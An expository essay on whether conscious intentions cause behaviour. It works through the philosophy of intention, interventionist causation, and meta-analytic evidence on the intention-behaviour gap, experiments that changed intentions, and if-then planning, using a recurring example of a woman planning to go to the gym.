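# Whether Conscious Intentions Cause Behaviour, and What That Means for Attributing Goals

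## What it means to intend, to cause and to have a goal

An intention is a commitment to do something, either now or later. People explain most of what they do by their intentions, and they blame each other more for deliberate harm than for accidents. But psychologists have shown that people often fail to do what they say they intend, and some neuroscientists argue that the conscious decision to move comes too late to start the movement. Both lines of research matter for judging what an agent is trying to achieve, whether the agent is a person or an artificial system that produces statements about its own aims.

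A woman says on Friday, "I'll go to the gym on Monday at seven." On Monday morning her bag is by the door, and she may or may not pick it up.

### Intention, desire, prediction and wish

Her sentence on Friday could express several states of mind. She might only want to go to the gym, in which case she can also want to sleep in, and can still be weighing the two on Sunday night. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that an intention ends the weighing. On his account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) presents it, even her strongest desire falls short of an intention, because she can have it without committing herself to act. If she intends to go, she tends not to reopen the question, and she starts to plan how to do it. She checks that her shoes are dry and turns down an invitation to breakfast at half past seven. If she intends to go and believes that she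 will only wake up with an alarm, but has no intention of setting one, her attitudes do not fit together. She can fix this by setting the alarm or by giving up on the gym. Yaffe (2022), in *What is an intention?*, treats a view of this kind as the dominant one among philosophers. On that view, intentions help people avoid wasting effort on practical questions they have already answered, and let them coordinate with their own later selves.

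Her words also have the form of a prediction. A housemate who knows her habits could say "She'll go on Monday" and mean only that it is likely. The woman can make predictions about herself too, and may expect to be sore on Tuesday without intending to be. The distinction between predicting and intending is less clear than these examples suggest, because many philosophers think that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it. Paul Grice noticed how odd it sounds to say "I intend to go, but I might not", and some writers identify intention with a kind of belief. So if what she says on Friday accurately predicts what she does on Monday, one possible reason is that she knows herself well.

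Wishes are less restricted than either. She can wish that the gym were nearer or that she had gone last month, though neither is something she can now do. By contrast, Donald Davidson held that nobody can intend what she believes to be impossible.

Some philosophers reject the idea that an intention is a state of mind that causes the act. Elizabeth Anscombe denied that an intention causes, in the ordinary sense, the act that carries it out. Philosophers who follow her have proposed that a woman who intends to go to the gym on Monday is already engaged in going, much as people say "I'm visiting my sister next week". But if she intends to walk by the shortest route and takes a wrong turn, it is hard to explain how her walking aims at the shortest route without mentioning the intention she has in mind. The view that intentions are mental states is now orthodox in the philosophy of action, and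 experiments on whether intentions cause behaviour presuppose it.

### From Friday's plan to Monday's hand

On Friday the woman has a distal intention, an intention to do something later. When she settles on picking up the bag now, she has a proximal intention. *Folk psychology and proximal intentions* (Mele, Nadelhoffer and Khoudary, 2021) also counts an intention to continue doing something as proximal, which would cover her staying on the treadmill after she has thought about stopping.

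Pacherie (2008), in *The phenomenology of action*, adds a level of motor intentions and describes a cascade in which distal intentions generate proximal ones, which generate motor ones. The distal intention is general. On Friday the woman does not know exactly where her bag will be, and she has to remember the plan all weekend. The proximal intention ties the plan to what she can see, this bag by this door. The motor intention fixes details she never thinks about, such as how wide to open her hand for the strap. In Pacherie's model, the distal intention stays in force after she starts moving. If she remembers on the way to the bus that she promised to be home for a delivery, she weighs that against her overall plan and may turn back.

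Part of the evidence for a separate motor level comes from a pointing experiment by Yves Rossetti and his co-workers, which Pacherie describes. Participants pointed at a green target that sometimes jumped, changed colour or did both just as the hand set off. They were told to follow the target if it only jumped, but to stop if it changed colour. When it did both, within a window of about 200 to 290 milliseconds, participants made a fast correction and pointed at the new position instead of stopping, even though they intended to obey the instruction.

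Philosophers disagree about whether such processes should be called intentions. Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2014), in *Intention and Motor Representation in Purposive Action*, argue against treating motor representation as merely a variety of intention. Brozzo, in *Motor Intentions*, argues that some of Pacherie's motor intentions don't meet the constraints on intentions. Pacherie admits that people have at best partial access to motor intentions, but she still calls them intentions because they represent goals and the means to those goals, and cause what they represent. The experimental result holds whether or not these processes are called intentions.

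The dispute about proximal intentions matters for the claim that conscious decisions come too late. That claim is based on laboratory tasks in which participants press a button whenever they feel like it, and the philosopher Marcela Herdova denies that proximal intentions are present in these tasks. Mele and colleagues tested how ordinary speakers see such cases. They gave 197 people short scenarios and asked them to rate their agreement with statements about them on a scale from 1 to 7. In one, a student in a neuroscience experiment presses an orange button. The statement that he intended to press it got an average rating of 6.27, compared with 2.08 for the statement that he intended to produce the accompanying brain wave. Ordinary speakers, then, readily ascribe intentions to people who act with hardly any thought. But this is evidence about the concept of intention, and Mele himself thinks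 that whether a proximal intention is at work in every intentional act is partly a question for neuroscience.

### The state, the awareness and the report

People use "conscious intention" for an intention itself, for the awareness of having it, and for what someone says about it afterwards. Pacherie (2006), in *Towards a dynamic theory of intentions*, distinguishes the intention from the awareness of having it. Someone's intention to get a bag, for example, is conscious in one sense if she is conscious of that goal. It is conscious in a second, more demanding sense if she is also aware of the intention as her own. People who are busy acting mostly attend to the world, so Pacherie expects that they are often conscious of their goal without being aware of their intention in this way. She thinks the debate over mental causation is mainly about the first sense.

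Suppose that on Monday the woman is on the phone to her sister when, at twenty to seven, she picks up the bag and leaves. She sees the bag and knows where she is taking it, but her mind is on the call and she never notices herself intending anything. Later her sister asks when she decided to go, and she says, "Just before I picked up my bag." She had an intention but was not aware of it as an intention at the time, yet her report puts a time on that awareness. A person can also report an intention she doesn't have, as the woman did on Friday if she only said what a keen friend wanted to hear. Pacherie points out that a person can mistake a passing thought for an intention because the thought happens to fit what she did next.

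An avowal is a statement about what one intends or why one acted. Researchers studying awareness usually have to rely on avowals, so a participant who had an intention may still report it wrongly because of her memory or her choice of words.

Slors (2019), in *Two Distinctions That Help to Chart the Interplay Between Conscious and Unconscious*, also distinguishes intentions that people consciously form from intentions that they merely become conscious of. If, on Friday, the woman compared Monday with Tuesday and chose between them, she consciously formed her intention. On Monday she may just become aware that she is about to get up. An experimenter who tells people to move whenever they like will mostly study intentions of the second kind, since one moment is as good as another and there is nothing to deliberate about.

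### What it takes for an intention to cause something

A person's intention to go to the gym could precede her visit and predict it perfectly without causing it. The interventionist account of causation provides a stricter test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* discusses versions of this account by Judea Pearl and James Woodward. An intervention is a change that someone makes to one variable from outside, without changing the other causes of the outcome or affecting the outcome by another route. On this account, an intention causes a behaviour if changing the intention alone would change the behaviour.

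Pearl's notation distinguishes two probabilities. P(B given I) is the probability of going to the gym among people who happen to have the intention to go. P(B given do(I)) is the probability of going if someone gave the whole population that intention. *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) illustrates the difference with a barometer. Rain is likely when the reading is low, because air pressure affects both, but setting the reading to low by hand does not change the chance of rain.

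The two probabilities can lie very far apart. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) contains a small model in which a common cause fixes both X and Y, and X has no effect on Y. Observing X makes Y certain, whereas setting X leaves Y exactly as probable as the common cause. To see what this would mean for the woman, suppose that a friend with a car rings her on three Fridays out of ten. Whenever he rings, she forms the intention to go, and on Monday he comes to the door and takes her along. When he does not ring, she forms no intention and stays at home. Anyone who keeps a record will find that she goes on every Monday for which she had the intention and on no others:

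P(B given I) = 1

Now let someone plant the intention every Friday without affecting the friend. She still goes only when he turns up:

P(B given do(I)) = 0.3

If we removed the intention every Friday, she would also go on 30 per cent of Mondays. In this invented case, her intention works like the barometer reading.

Real intentions are harder to study because nobody can create one directly. Researchers have to influence them indirectly, for instance by trying to persuade people, and persuasion may also affect behaviour in ways that don't involve the intention. It might make the woman more confident, or just remind her that Monday is coming. In that case, a rise in attendance does not show that the intention produced it.

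Under the definition, an intention can cause an action without starting the causal chain. The friend's call may cause her intention, which may still cause her to go. Pacherie makes this point against the idea that only the first link in a chain counts as a cause. An intention can also cause an act that is not intentional. In a standard example, a man intends to shake as a signal to his confederate, but the intention makes him so nervous that he shakes unintentionally.

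An intention's average effect can also differ from its effect in a single case. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's "ladder of causation", whose rungs are seeing, doing and imagining. An experiment can show that people go more often when someone strengthens their intentions, which is a result about doing. Whether this woman would have stayed in bed on this Monday if she had formed no intention on Friday is a question about imagining, and an average over many people is not enough to answer it.

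### Three questions that people run together

The research on intentions bears on three questions. Do distal intentions change later behaviour? Do conscious proximal intentions start movements? Do people accurately report their reasons for acting?

Suppose the woman packs her bag and sets an alarm because of her intention on Friday, and would otherwise have slept until nine. Her distal intention has changed her behaviour. Her brain may still begin to prepare the reach for the bag before she is aware of deciding to reach, as Benjamin Libet claimed about simple hand movements in the 1980s. Slors sees no contradiction between the two bodies of research, because the conscious intentions that seem ineffective are roughly those that occur directly before acting, while the effective ones are often longer-term. Showing that proximal intentions cause behaviour would not settle whether distal ones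 do either. Her decision at the door might start the movement of her arm even if she had forgotten Friday's plan by Sunday and it contributed nothing.

Intentions can affect behaviour even when people often fail to act on them. If the woman goes on half of the Mondays when someone gives her the intention, and would go on one in ten without it, the intention has a large effect even though she fails to act on it half the time.

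People can be wrong about their reasons even when their intentions cause what they do. Suppose a woman says she goes to training for her health, but she would never have formed the intention to go if a colleague she likes did not train at seven. Her intention still caused her to go. She can also be right about her reasons in a week when her intention had no effect, for example if she says, "I only went because he came and fetched me." Pacherie complains that people often confuse whether mental states cause actions with whether the experience of causing them is accurate, and then treat mistakes in the experience as evidence that there is no mental causation at all.

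### What it means to attribute a goal

Attributing a goal to the woman means claiming that she is pursuing a particular outcome, such as being at the gym by seven. This is a stronger claim than saying that her behaviour leads to that outcome, because an agent can knowingly bring about an outcome without pursuing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case from Anscombe in which a man's job is to pump water into a house's cistern, and he keeps pumping after he realises that the water contains poison. He poisons the people inside and is to blame for it, but he has no desire to harm them, and their deaths are not his goal in pumping.

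The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action describes a picture of human agency in which a person has commonly adopted her goal after weighing her options and is immediately aware of what she is aiming at. If this always held, and people were honest, we could learn their goals just by asking. A neighbour who meets the woman with her bag at twenty to seven can ask her and rely on what she says. He can also go by her behaviour, especially when something gets in her way. If she walks when the bus does not come, and turns back when she hears that the gym has closed for the day, the gym was probably her goal. Or he can consider the mechanism, meaning whatever inside her produces the behaviour. She may be acting on a plan she has kept in mind since Friday, or she may have a habit of leaving the house at that hour with whatever is by the door.

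These three sources of evidence can conflict. The woman may sincerely say that she goes to the gym for the exercise, yet walk past it on mornings when her colleague's car is missing from the car park. A neighbour who relies on what she says and another who watches her route will then attribute different goals to her. Neither can settle the disagreement by pointing to where she ends up, because on most Mondays she both sees her colleague and gets exercise.

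## How well stated intentions predict behaviour, and what happens when they are changed

The more often people do what they say they intend to do, the more the neighbour should rely on what the woman says. In several hundred studies, psychologists have recorded people's intentions and then checked what they did, mostly in areas of health such as exercise, diet and cancer screening. In a smaller number of experiments, they have tried to change people's intentions to see whether their behaviour changed too.

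### How researchers measure an intention

Researchers usually measure an intention by asking people how far they agree with a statement about their own future behaviour. Conner and Norman (2022), in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, give the example "I intend to engage in physical activity at least five times per week", answered on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". People who agree count as intenders, and the distance of their answer from the midpoint indicates how strong their intention is. Researchers distinguish intentions to perform a particular behaviour, like this one, from intentions to reach a goal, such as "I intend to get fit". Few of the studies described here concern goal intentions.

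*Why do even strong intenders sometimes fail to act?* (Conner and Norman, 2024) describes a study similar to the woman's case. The participants were 392 student members of a university sports centre in the north of England. In autumn 2011, they rated on a seven-point scale whether they would exercise there at least three times a week over the next few months. The researchers then counted each student's visits over the following two weeks from the centre's swipe-card records. Members averaged 1.44 visits a week, and the 127 who had chosen the top of the scale averaged 2.91. The correlation between rating and visits was .44.

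These students rated a statement about what they would do, without the word "intend", so their ratings were close to predictions. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour*, point out that people's predictions of their own behaviour correlate better with what they later do than their intentions do. People making a prediction consider both whether they want to act and whether they will be able to. A questionnaire can therefore predict behaviour better by measuring something other than intention.

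### The size of the correlation

In 2002 the psychologist Paschal Sheeran pooled ten meta-analyses covering 422 studies and found an average correlation of .53 between intentions and later behaviour. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) reports this result. A correlation of 0 would mean that intentions don't help predict behaviour, and 1 would mean that they predict it perfectly. *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) pools six meta-analyses, most of them more recent than Sheeran's, and finds a correlation of .42 across 465 studies. The averages in the six range from .40 for health behaviours in general to .58 for driving.

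Squaring the correlation between intentions and behaviour gives the share of the variance in behaviour between people that intentions account for. This is 28 per cent for Sheeran's figure and about 18 per cent for the newer one. The US National Cancer Institute, relying on older meta-analyses, puts it at 20 to 30 per cent for health behaviours. Even shares this small can go with large differences in what people do. Suppose half of a group intend to do something and half of the group end up doing it. With a correlation of .42, 71 per cent of the intenders act, compared with 29 per cent of everyone else.

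Much of this predictive power comes from people who intend to keep doing what they already do. A student who has gone to the gym three times a week since September will probably say she intends to go, and will probably go, whether or not her intention contributes anything. Researchers therefore compare people whose past behaviour was similar. In Conner and Norman's 2025 review, the average correlation between intention and behaviour is only .22 across the 239 studies that permit this comparison. Intentions then account for about 5 per cent of the variance that past behaviour leaves unexplained.

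The correction may be too large. The student's visits since September may themselves have come from earlier intentions, and the correction leaves out the effect of those intentions. People also tend to report their past and later behaviour on the same kind of questionnaire, which inflates the agreement between the two. Conner and Norman raise this problem for studies of attitudes, and it applies to intentions too.

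### People who intend to act and don't

A correlation does not show whether the mismatches come from people who intend to act but don't, or from people who act without intending to. To find out, Sheeran and Sheina Orbell divided people into four groups in 1998, by whether they intended to act and whether they acted. *Implementation intentions* (Prestwich et al., 2015) describes this method. Rhodes and de Bruijn (2013), in *How big is the physical activity intention-behaviour gap?*, applied it to 10 studies of exercise with 3,899 participants, counting people as active if they met public health guidelines. The table gives their results, using the group names from *How we are misinterpreting physical activity intention*.

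| | Did not act | Acted |
|---|---|---|
| **Did not intend to act** | Disinclined abstainers: 21% | Disinclined actors: 2% |
| **Intended to act** | Inclined abstainers: 36% | Inclined actors: 42% |

The percentages are shares of all participants, and add up to 101 because of rounding. The 78 per cent who intended to be active include 36 per cent who did not manage it, so the intention–behaviour gap is 36 out of 78, or 46 per cent. Jackson (2023), in *There remains a significant intention-behavior gap in physical activity*, reports a gap of 47.6 per cent from a later meta-analysis. Conner and Norman (2024) give 42 per cent as the share of intenders who act, but that is the share of all participants. The share of intenders who acted is 42 out of 78, or 54 per cent.

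Inclined abstainers, who intend to exercise but don't, account for nearly all of the mismatch between intention and behaviour. Of every 44 people who met the guidelines, 42 had said they would. In these studies, a stated lack of intention therefore predicted behaviour better than a stated intention did. About 56 per cent of all participants stayed inactive, compared with 91 per cent of those who had no intention of exercising. Among those who did intend to exercise, about 54 per cent did so, only 10 points above the rate for all participants, partly because most participants intended to exercise.

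These figures describe much the same relationship as the correlations. If intending and acting are each scored as yes or no, the table gives a correlation of .38, close to the average of .42 for exercise in one of the meta-analyses that Conner and Norman pooled. Nearly half of the people who intend to act can therefore fail to do so even when the correlation is one that most psychologists would regard as fairly strong.

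People with stronger intentions act on them more often. In one study of physical activity that Conner and Norman cite, 28 per cent of participants who scored 5 on a seven-point scale of intention strength did the recommended amount, compared with 33 per cent of those who scored 6 and 51 per cent of those who scored 7, so about half of those with the highest score still did not do it.

### Intentions that last and intentions that don't

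Some people change their minds before the time comes to act. If the woman decides on Sunday that she will spend Monday with her sister, she no longer intends to go to the gym, so not going isn't a failure to carry out her intention. But a researcher who questioned her only on Friday will count her as an inclined abstainer.

Researchers measure how stable an intention is by asking about it twice and comparing the answers. Mark Conner and Gaston Godin did this across seven studies of physical activity. The correlation between intention and behaviour was .60 among people with relatively stable intentions and .27 among people with relatively unstable ones, so intention accounted for 36 per cent of the variance in behaviour in the first group and 7 per cent in the second. In *What Predicts the Physical Activity Intention-Behavior Gap?*, Rhodes, Cox and Sayar (2022) reviewed 13 tests of whether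 stability affects how well intentions predict exercise, and 10 supported the effect. Sheeran and Webb consider stability the best indicator of whether someone will carry out an intention. They think several other influences, such as how much people expect to regret not acting, work by making intentions more stable.

The result fits Bratman's view that an intention settles a question, since someone whose answer changes from week to week hasn't really settled it. But it doesn't show that stability makes intentions more effective, because the researchers measured stability rather than assigning it. Some of the difference between .60 and .27 may come from people's circumstances. For example, a woman with fixed working hours and a friend who drives her to the gym every Monday will probably report the same intention both times she is asked, and also go to the gym.

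### Is the gap an artefact?

Part of the gap may come from the way researchers define and measure it. Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the cross-section*, point out that researchers use "gap" both for the share of intenders who fail to act and for the variance in behaviour that intentions leave unexplained. For physical activity, the unexplained variance is more than 70 per cent, but this doesn't mean that people fail to act 70 per cent of the time. In a group where everyone who intends to exercise does so, some for one hour a week and others for five, intentions could leave much of the variance unexplained even though nobody failed to act on them.

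Researchers also measure behaviour that differs from what they asked people about. They may ask whether people intend to exercise for at least 20 minutes five times a week, and then record the total energy used in exercise. Someone who intends to take five short walks, and takes them, can still get a low score. Most studies also compare different people, although the gap is supposed to be between one person's intention and her own behaviour. Jekauc and colleagues cite a study in which 71 per cent of the variance in daily exercise intentions came from changes within the same person from one day to the next, nearly all of which a single questionnaire would miss.

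But better measurement does not close the gap. Conner and Norman noted in 2022 that when one meta-analysis corrected for random error in the questionnaires, the correlation rose only from .40 to .43. The gap is wider when behaviour is measured objectively. Intentions and people's sense of how much control they have together explain 31 per cent of the variance in self-reported behaviour, but only 20 per cent in objective measures. At the sports centre, where the statement and the card records matched fairly well, intention explained 19 per cent of the variance in visits. The strongest intenders averaged 2.91 visits a week, close to the three or more they had announced. But the standard deviation was 2.64 visits, so many must have come much less often and others more.

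Rhodes and de Bruijn address the related worry that the gap consists of people who intended to exercise six times and managed five. They set the threshold at public health guidelines, so their inclined abstainers, who intended to meet it but didn't, missed a level of exercise that matters for health. People also fail at tasks so simple that poor measurement is an unlikely explanation. In an experiment that Sheeran and Webb describe, 8 per cent of healthy young participants forgot to carry out an intention after a delay of five seconds. When the experimenters divided participants' attention, 24 per cent forgot. Poor measurement and changes of mind explain some of the gap, but people also fail to do what they still intend.

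### What happens when experimenters change intentions

All these correlations could arise even if intentions caused nothing, as in the invented case of the friend with a car. In *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006), Thomas Webb and Sheeran therefore collected experiments that come closer to an intervention. In each one, researchers randomly assigned people to a treatment or comparison group, the treatment significantly strengthened the relevant intention, and the researchers then compared the groups' behaviour. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed much beforehand in habits, friends or free time.

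In a later experiment, Paul Norman and colleagues sent messages arguing against binge drinking to a random selection of new students about a month before they arrived at a British university. These students then had weaker intentions to binge than students who received no messages. Over their first six months at university, they also reported drinking less alcohol and bingeing less often.

Webb and Sheeran found 47 experimental tests that met their conditions. They expressed the results as d, the difference between the averages of the treatment and comparison groups divided by the standard deviation. The treatments changed intentions by 0.66 and behaviour by 0.36. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the treatment group had a stronger intention to act than about 75 per cent of the comparison group, and performed the behaviour more than about 64 per cent of them did.

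With a correlation of .53, people who differ by one standard deviation in intention differ by an average of .53 standard deviations in behaviour. If that whole relationship were causal, raising intention by 0.66 standard deviations would raise behaviour by 0.66 × 0.53, or 0.35, which is almost exactly what Webb and Sheeran found. So the fact that behaviour changed less than intention doesn't support Prestwich et al.'s conclusion that people's intentions have less control over their behaviour than correlational studies had suggested.

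Two later meta-analyses of the same kind cover narrower ranges of behaviour. *Experimental evidence for the intention-behavior relationship in the physical activity domain* (Rhodes and Dickau, 2012) covers 11 randomised studies of exercise. *Effective techniques for changing physical activity and healthy eating intentions and behaviour* (McDermott, Oliver and colleagues, 2016) covers 25 reports on exercise and diet, and did not require full randomisation. The last column of the table divides the change in behaviour by the change in intention.

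| Meta-analysis | Change in intention (d) | Change in behaviour (d) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and Sheeran, 47 tests | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Rhodes and Dickau, 11 studies | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| McDermott and colleagues, 25 reports | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.64 |

Rhodes and Dickau thought the effect on exercise might be too small to matter in practice, and suggested that correlational studies had exaggerated the influence of intentions. Their estimate is too imprecise to show such exaggeration. A correlation of .42 would predict a change in exercise of 0.19, which lies within their 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.06 to 0.23. Still, exercise seems harder to change than diet. McDermott and colleagues report an effect of 0.29 on exercise and 0.59 on healthy eating, though the treatments' effects on intentions to exercise and to eat healthily did not differ significantly.

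McDermott and colleagues also looked for the techniques responsible. Treatments that told people about the general consequences of a behaviour had larger effects on intention, but neither this technique nor any other had significantly larger effects on behaviour. If stronger intentions lead to more action, a technique that is better at strengthening them should also be better at changing what people do. But with only 29 treatments to test 22 techniques, the researchers could easily have missed a real difference.

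### How much of the effect goes through intention

How much of the change in behaviour came from the change in intention depends on what else the treatments did. The simplest assumption is that they affected behaviour only by changing intention. If so, the 0.66 change in intention produced the whole 0.36 change in behaviour, and raising intention by one standard deviation raises behaviour by about 0.55 standard deviations.

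Webb and Sheeran's own data count against this assumption. Conner and Norman's 2025 review describes 15 further tests in which the treatments changed intention by an average of only 0.07, yet behaviour still changed by 0.20. Unless bias in the studies explains that change in behaviour, something other than stronger intentions must have produced most of it.

These 15 tests make a second estimate possible. Let b be the change in behaviour that a change of one standard deviation in intention produces, and let c be the change that the treatment produces by any other route. If b and c are the same in both sets of tests, then:

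0.36 = 0.66b + c

0.20 = 0.07b + c

Subtracting one equation from the other removes c:

b = (0.36 − 0.20) / (0.66 − 0.07) ≈ 0.27

The other routes then contribute about 0.18, so roughly half of the change in behaviour in the 47 tests comes through intention. At the sports centre, the standard deviation was 2.09 visits a week. If these estimates held there, strengthening a student's intention by one standard deviation would add about 1.1 visits a week on the higher estimate and about 0.6 on the lower one.

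Other experiments suggest that persuasion works partly by routes other than intention. In *The impact of changing attitudes, norms, and self-efficacy on health-related intentions*, Sheeran, Maki and colleagues examined 193 experimental tests of treatments aimed at attitudes, social norms or people's confidence in their own abilities. According to Conner and Norman, the 87 treatments in that analysis that improved attitudes changed intentions by 0.48 and behaviour by 0.38. They also report that the change in intentions accounted for only part of the change in behaviour, which makes the figure of 0.55 look too high.

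The lower estimate, 0.27, assumes that the treatments in the 15 tests affected behaviour by routes other than intention about as much as those in the other 47 did. Nobody assigned treatments to the two sets at random. The treatments that changed intentions may have been more powerful overall, with larger effects by other routes too, and in that case even 0.27 is too high. But some of the 15 tests may have used treatments that help people act on intentions they already have. Such treatments would have unusually large effects by other routes, which would make 0.27 too low.

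The selection of studies makes both estimates less reliable. All three meta-analyses included only experiments with a significant change in intention, and McDermott and colleagues excluded 28 reports for lacking one. A small experiment is more likely to meet this criterion if chance has exaggerated its effect. Conner and Norman cite a meta-analysis of 70 treatments designed to change intentions. It included treatments whether or not they succeeded, and the average change was 0.34, about half of Webb and Sheeran's 0.66. If the real change in intention in the 47 tests was smaller than it appeared, each unit of change may have affected behaviour more than the estimates suggest. The results also describe only treatments that changed intentions, and many attempts to strengthen intentions achieve much less.

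Publication bias could distort the results in either direction. Journals may prefer experiments that change behaviour, which would inflate the 0.36. But the 0.20 may be even more inflated, because editors would find an experiment that changed behaviour alone more interesting than one that changed neither intentions nor behaviour. If so, subtracting 0.20 takes away too much. McDermott and colleagues searched for unpublished dissertations to reduce this problem, but only two of their 25 reports came from that search.

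People may also tell researchers what they think the researchers want to hear. Someone who has just read a message in favour of exercise may report more exercise than they did, which would make the treatment look more effective than it is. In Webb and Sheeran's data, though, changes in intention typically had larger effects on behaviour when it was measured objectively than when it was self-reported. This is reassuring, but the experiments with objective measures probably differed from the rest in other ways too.

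Webb and Sheeran also used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. They found that changes in intention carried part of the effect on behaviour. Treatments with larger effects on intentions also tended to have larger effects on behaviour, with a correlation of .57. Both findings are consistent with intentions causing behaviour, but a third factor could still cause both the intention and the behaviour, because the researchers randomised the treatment and only observed the intention that followed. If a message makes some people more confident, and their confidence both strengthens their intentions and gets them to the gym, the analysis will attribute to intention an effect that confidence produced. Errors in the questionnaire make the estimate of intention's effect too low, because the analysis leaves out effects that the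 questionnaire fails to pick up.

These experiments also mostly strengthened intentions that participants already had. Average intentions started low in only three of the studies that McDermott and colleagues included, and in most of the others participants were already inclined to exercise or eat well. Strengthening an intention is quite different from giving one to a person who has none, which is what P(B given do(I)) describes for the woman and the gym.

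The size of the effect also varied a good deal. Changing intentions made more difference when people had more control over the behaviour, and when researchers measured the behaviour within about 11 weeks. It made less difference in conditions that favour habit. The effect did not differ between student samples and other samples, which matters because psychologists so often study students.

Together, the experiments suggest that strengthening an intention to do something later probably makes people more likely to do it, but they do not establish how large the effect is. 0.27 is a better guess than 0.55 because it at least allows for other routes, but the true value could be higher or lower.

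### Asking about an intention can change behaviour

Asking people what they intend to do can change what they do. This is called the question–behaviour effect. In one study that Wood and colleagues describe, asking students about their intentions to exercise raised the share who reported exercising two months later from 14 to 26 per cent. Across 116 published tests, Wood and colleagues found an average effect size of 0.24. The effect was larger for easy behaviours, for socially desirable ones and among students. The real average may be smaller, because studies that find no effect are less likely to be published.

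It is unclear why this happens. The question may remind people of their attitudes and so make them more likely to act on them, but some researchers have found effects up to 12 months later, when those attitudes would presumably be less fresh in mind. Perhaps people notice that they haven't been doing what they think they should, and act to relieve the discomfort. Or they may imagine the behaviour in order to answer, which makes it seem more likely. Wood and colleagues tested whether the effect was larger in the studies where each explanation predicts it should be, and found little support for any of them.

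The effect is therefore weak evidence that intentions cause behaviour. The woman's sister might ask, "Are you going to the gym on Monday?" If the woman has not thought about it, she may form an intention in order to answer and then go because of it. Or she may answer without committing herself and go because the question reminded her that the gym opens early.

The question–behaviour effect can't explain the change of 0.20 in the tests where intentions hardly moved, because researchers had to question both groups to compare their intentions. But questioning the comparison group may have prompted some of its members to act, which would make the treatments look less effective than they were.

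Correlational studies have a different problem, because they ask every participant about their intentions. Wood and colleagues cite research in which asking had a stronger effect on people with favourable attitudes towards a behaviour, and sometimes made people with unfavourable attitudes less likely to do it. If asking generally pushes people towards what they already favour, people who have told a researcher their intentions will act on them more consistently than people who were never asked.

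## How plans, habits and unconscious goals shape what an intention does

After forming her intention on Friday, the woman still has to remember the plan, notice on Monday that the time has come, start, and keep going until she gets to the gym. Psychologists have tried to help people through these steps by having them plan when and where they will act. The results are some of the best evidence that conscious intentions affect behaviour. But habits can also produce behaviour, and perhaps so can goals people don't know they have.

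### Where intentions fail

Many people who fail to act on an intention say they forgot. In a study that Prestwich et al. describe, 70 per cent of the women who had intended to examine their breasts but had not done so gave this reason. Forgetting is easier to admit than not bothering, so the true share may be lower.

Experiments avoid this problem. In *Forgetting of Intentions in Demanding Situations Is Rapid*, Gilles Einstein, Mark McDaniel and colleagues (2003) gave 40 students a series of short computer tasks, such as sums and trivia questions, with a new task every minute. When the screen occasionally turned red for a second, the students had to wait until the current task ended, 5, 15 or 40 seconds later, and then press a key. They forgot on 8 per cent of occasions. Students who also had to listen to a stream of digits and count pairs of odd numbers forgot on 24 per cent. Both figures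 are averages over all three delays, although Sheeran and Webb give them for a delay of five seconds. Students did not forget significantly more often after 40 seconds than after 5.

At the end of the experiment, every student could still say what the red screen meant. They had kept the intention in that sense, but it did not always come to mind when they needed it. Einstein and colleagues suggest that people keep an intention active by returning to it now and then, which takes attention. In a later experiment, students answered 71 per cent of questions correctly when they had nothing to remember, and 62 per cent while they were waiting to press the key.

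The woman may remember her plan and still not go. She may find on Monday that her gym clothes are in the wash, or notice the time only after the bus has left. She may also have second thoughts, because on Friday she did not consider how tired she would be at half past six. Sheeran and Webb add that people who do get started often fail to check their progress, partly because they would rather not know how they are doing. Others put something else first. Among people who intended to exercise but did not, 45 per cent told researchers that they had been too busy.

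### How an if–then plan works

The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer proposed that people could avoid many of these failures by forming implementation intentions, which are plans of the form "if situation X arises, I will do Y". The woman who intends to go to the gym could add, "If my alarm rings at half past six on Monday, I will put on my gym clothes." Gollwitzer and his colleagues think that such a plan makes her more likely to notice the situation she has specified. They also think it links that situation to a response, so that she can start without thinking about whether to go.

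An experiment by Henk Aarts and colleagues, which Prestwich et al. describe, supports the first part of this account. Participants had to collect a coupon from a nearby room later. Half planned how they would collect it, while the other half planned how they would spend it. In an apparently unrelated task, those who had planned the collection were quicker to recognise words connected with the route, such as "corridor". Later, 80 per cent of them collected the coupon, compared with 50 per cent of the others.

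The evidence that plans make responses automatic is mixed. In several experiments, people who had made a plan responded faster and with less effort when the situation arose. But if the response were fully automatic, being busy with something else should not interfere with it. McDaniel and Scullin (2010), in *Implementation intention encoding does not automatize prospective memory responding*, found that plans helped people remember to act, but that people with plans still forgot more often when the other task became very demanding. Einstein and colleagues found no benefit in their busy conditions. Students who imagined themselves pressing the key when the task changed remembered to do so 81 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for those given ordinary instructions. With only 48 students, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The ordinary instructions also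 told students what to do and when, so both groups had something close to an if–then plan.

### How much planning helps

In 2006, Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran pooled 94 tests in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* and found that making a plan had an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who made a plan did better than about 74 per cent of the comparison group. *Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions* notes that most of the comparison groups had also formed an intention to reach the goal, so the effect measures what a plan adds to an intention.

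Later estimates are lower. *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) pooled 642 tests and found average effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. According to the website The Behavioral Scientist, the average was 0.36 over all outcomes and 0.27 for behaviour. An effect of 0.27 means that the average planner does better than about 61 per cent of the comparison group. The estimates depend on how researchers correct for unpublished studies. One method left the overall average almost unchanged at 0.35, while another reduced it to 0.15, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.08 to 0.22. *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* (Breitwieser and Reinelt, 2026) found an average effect of 0.31 across 42 studies.

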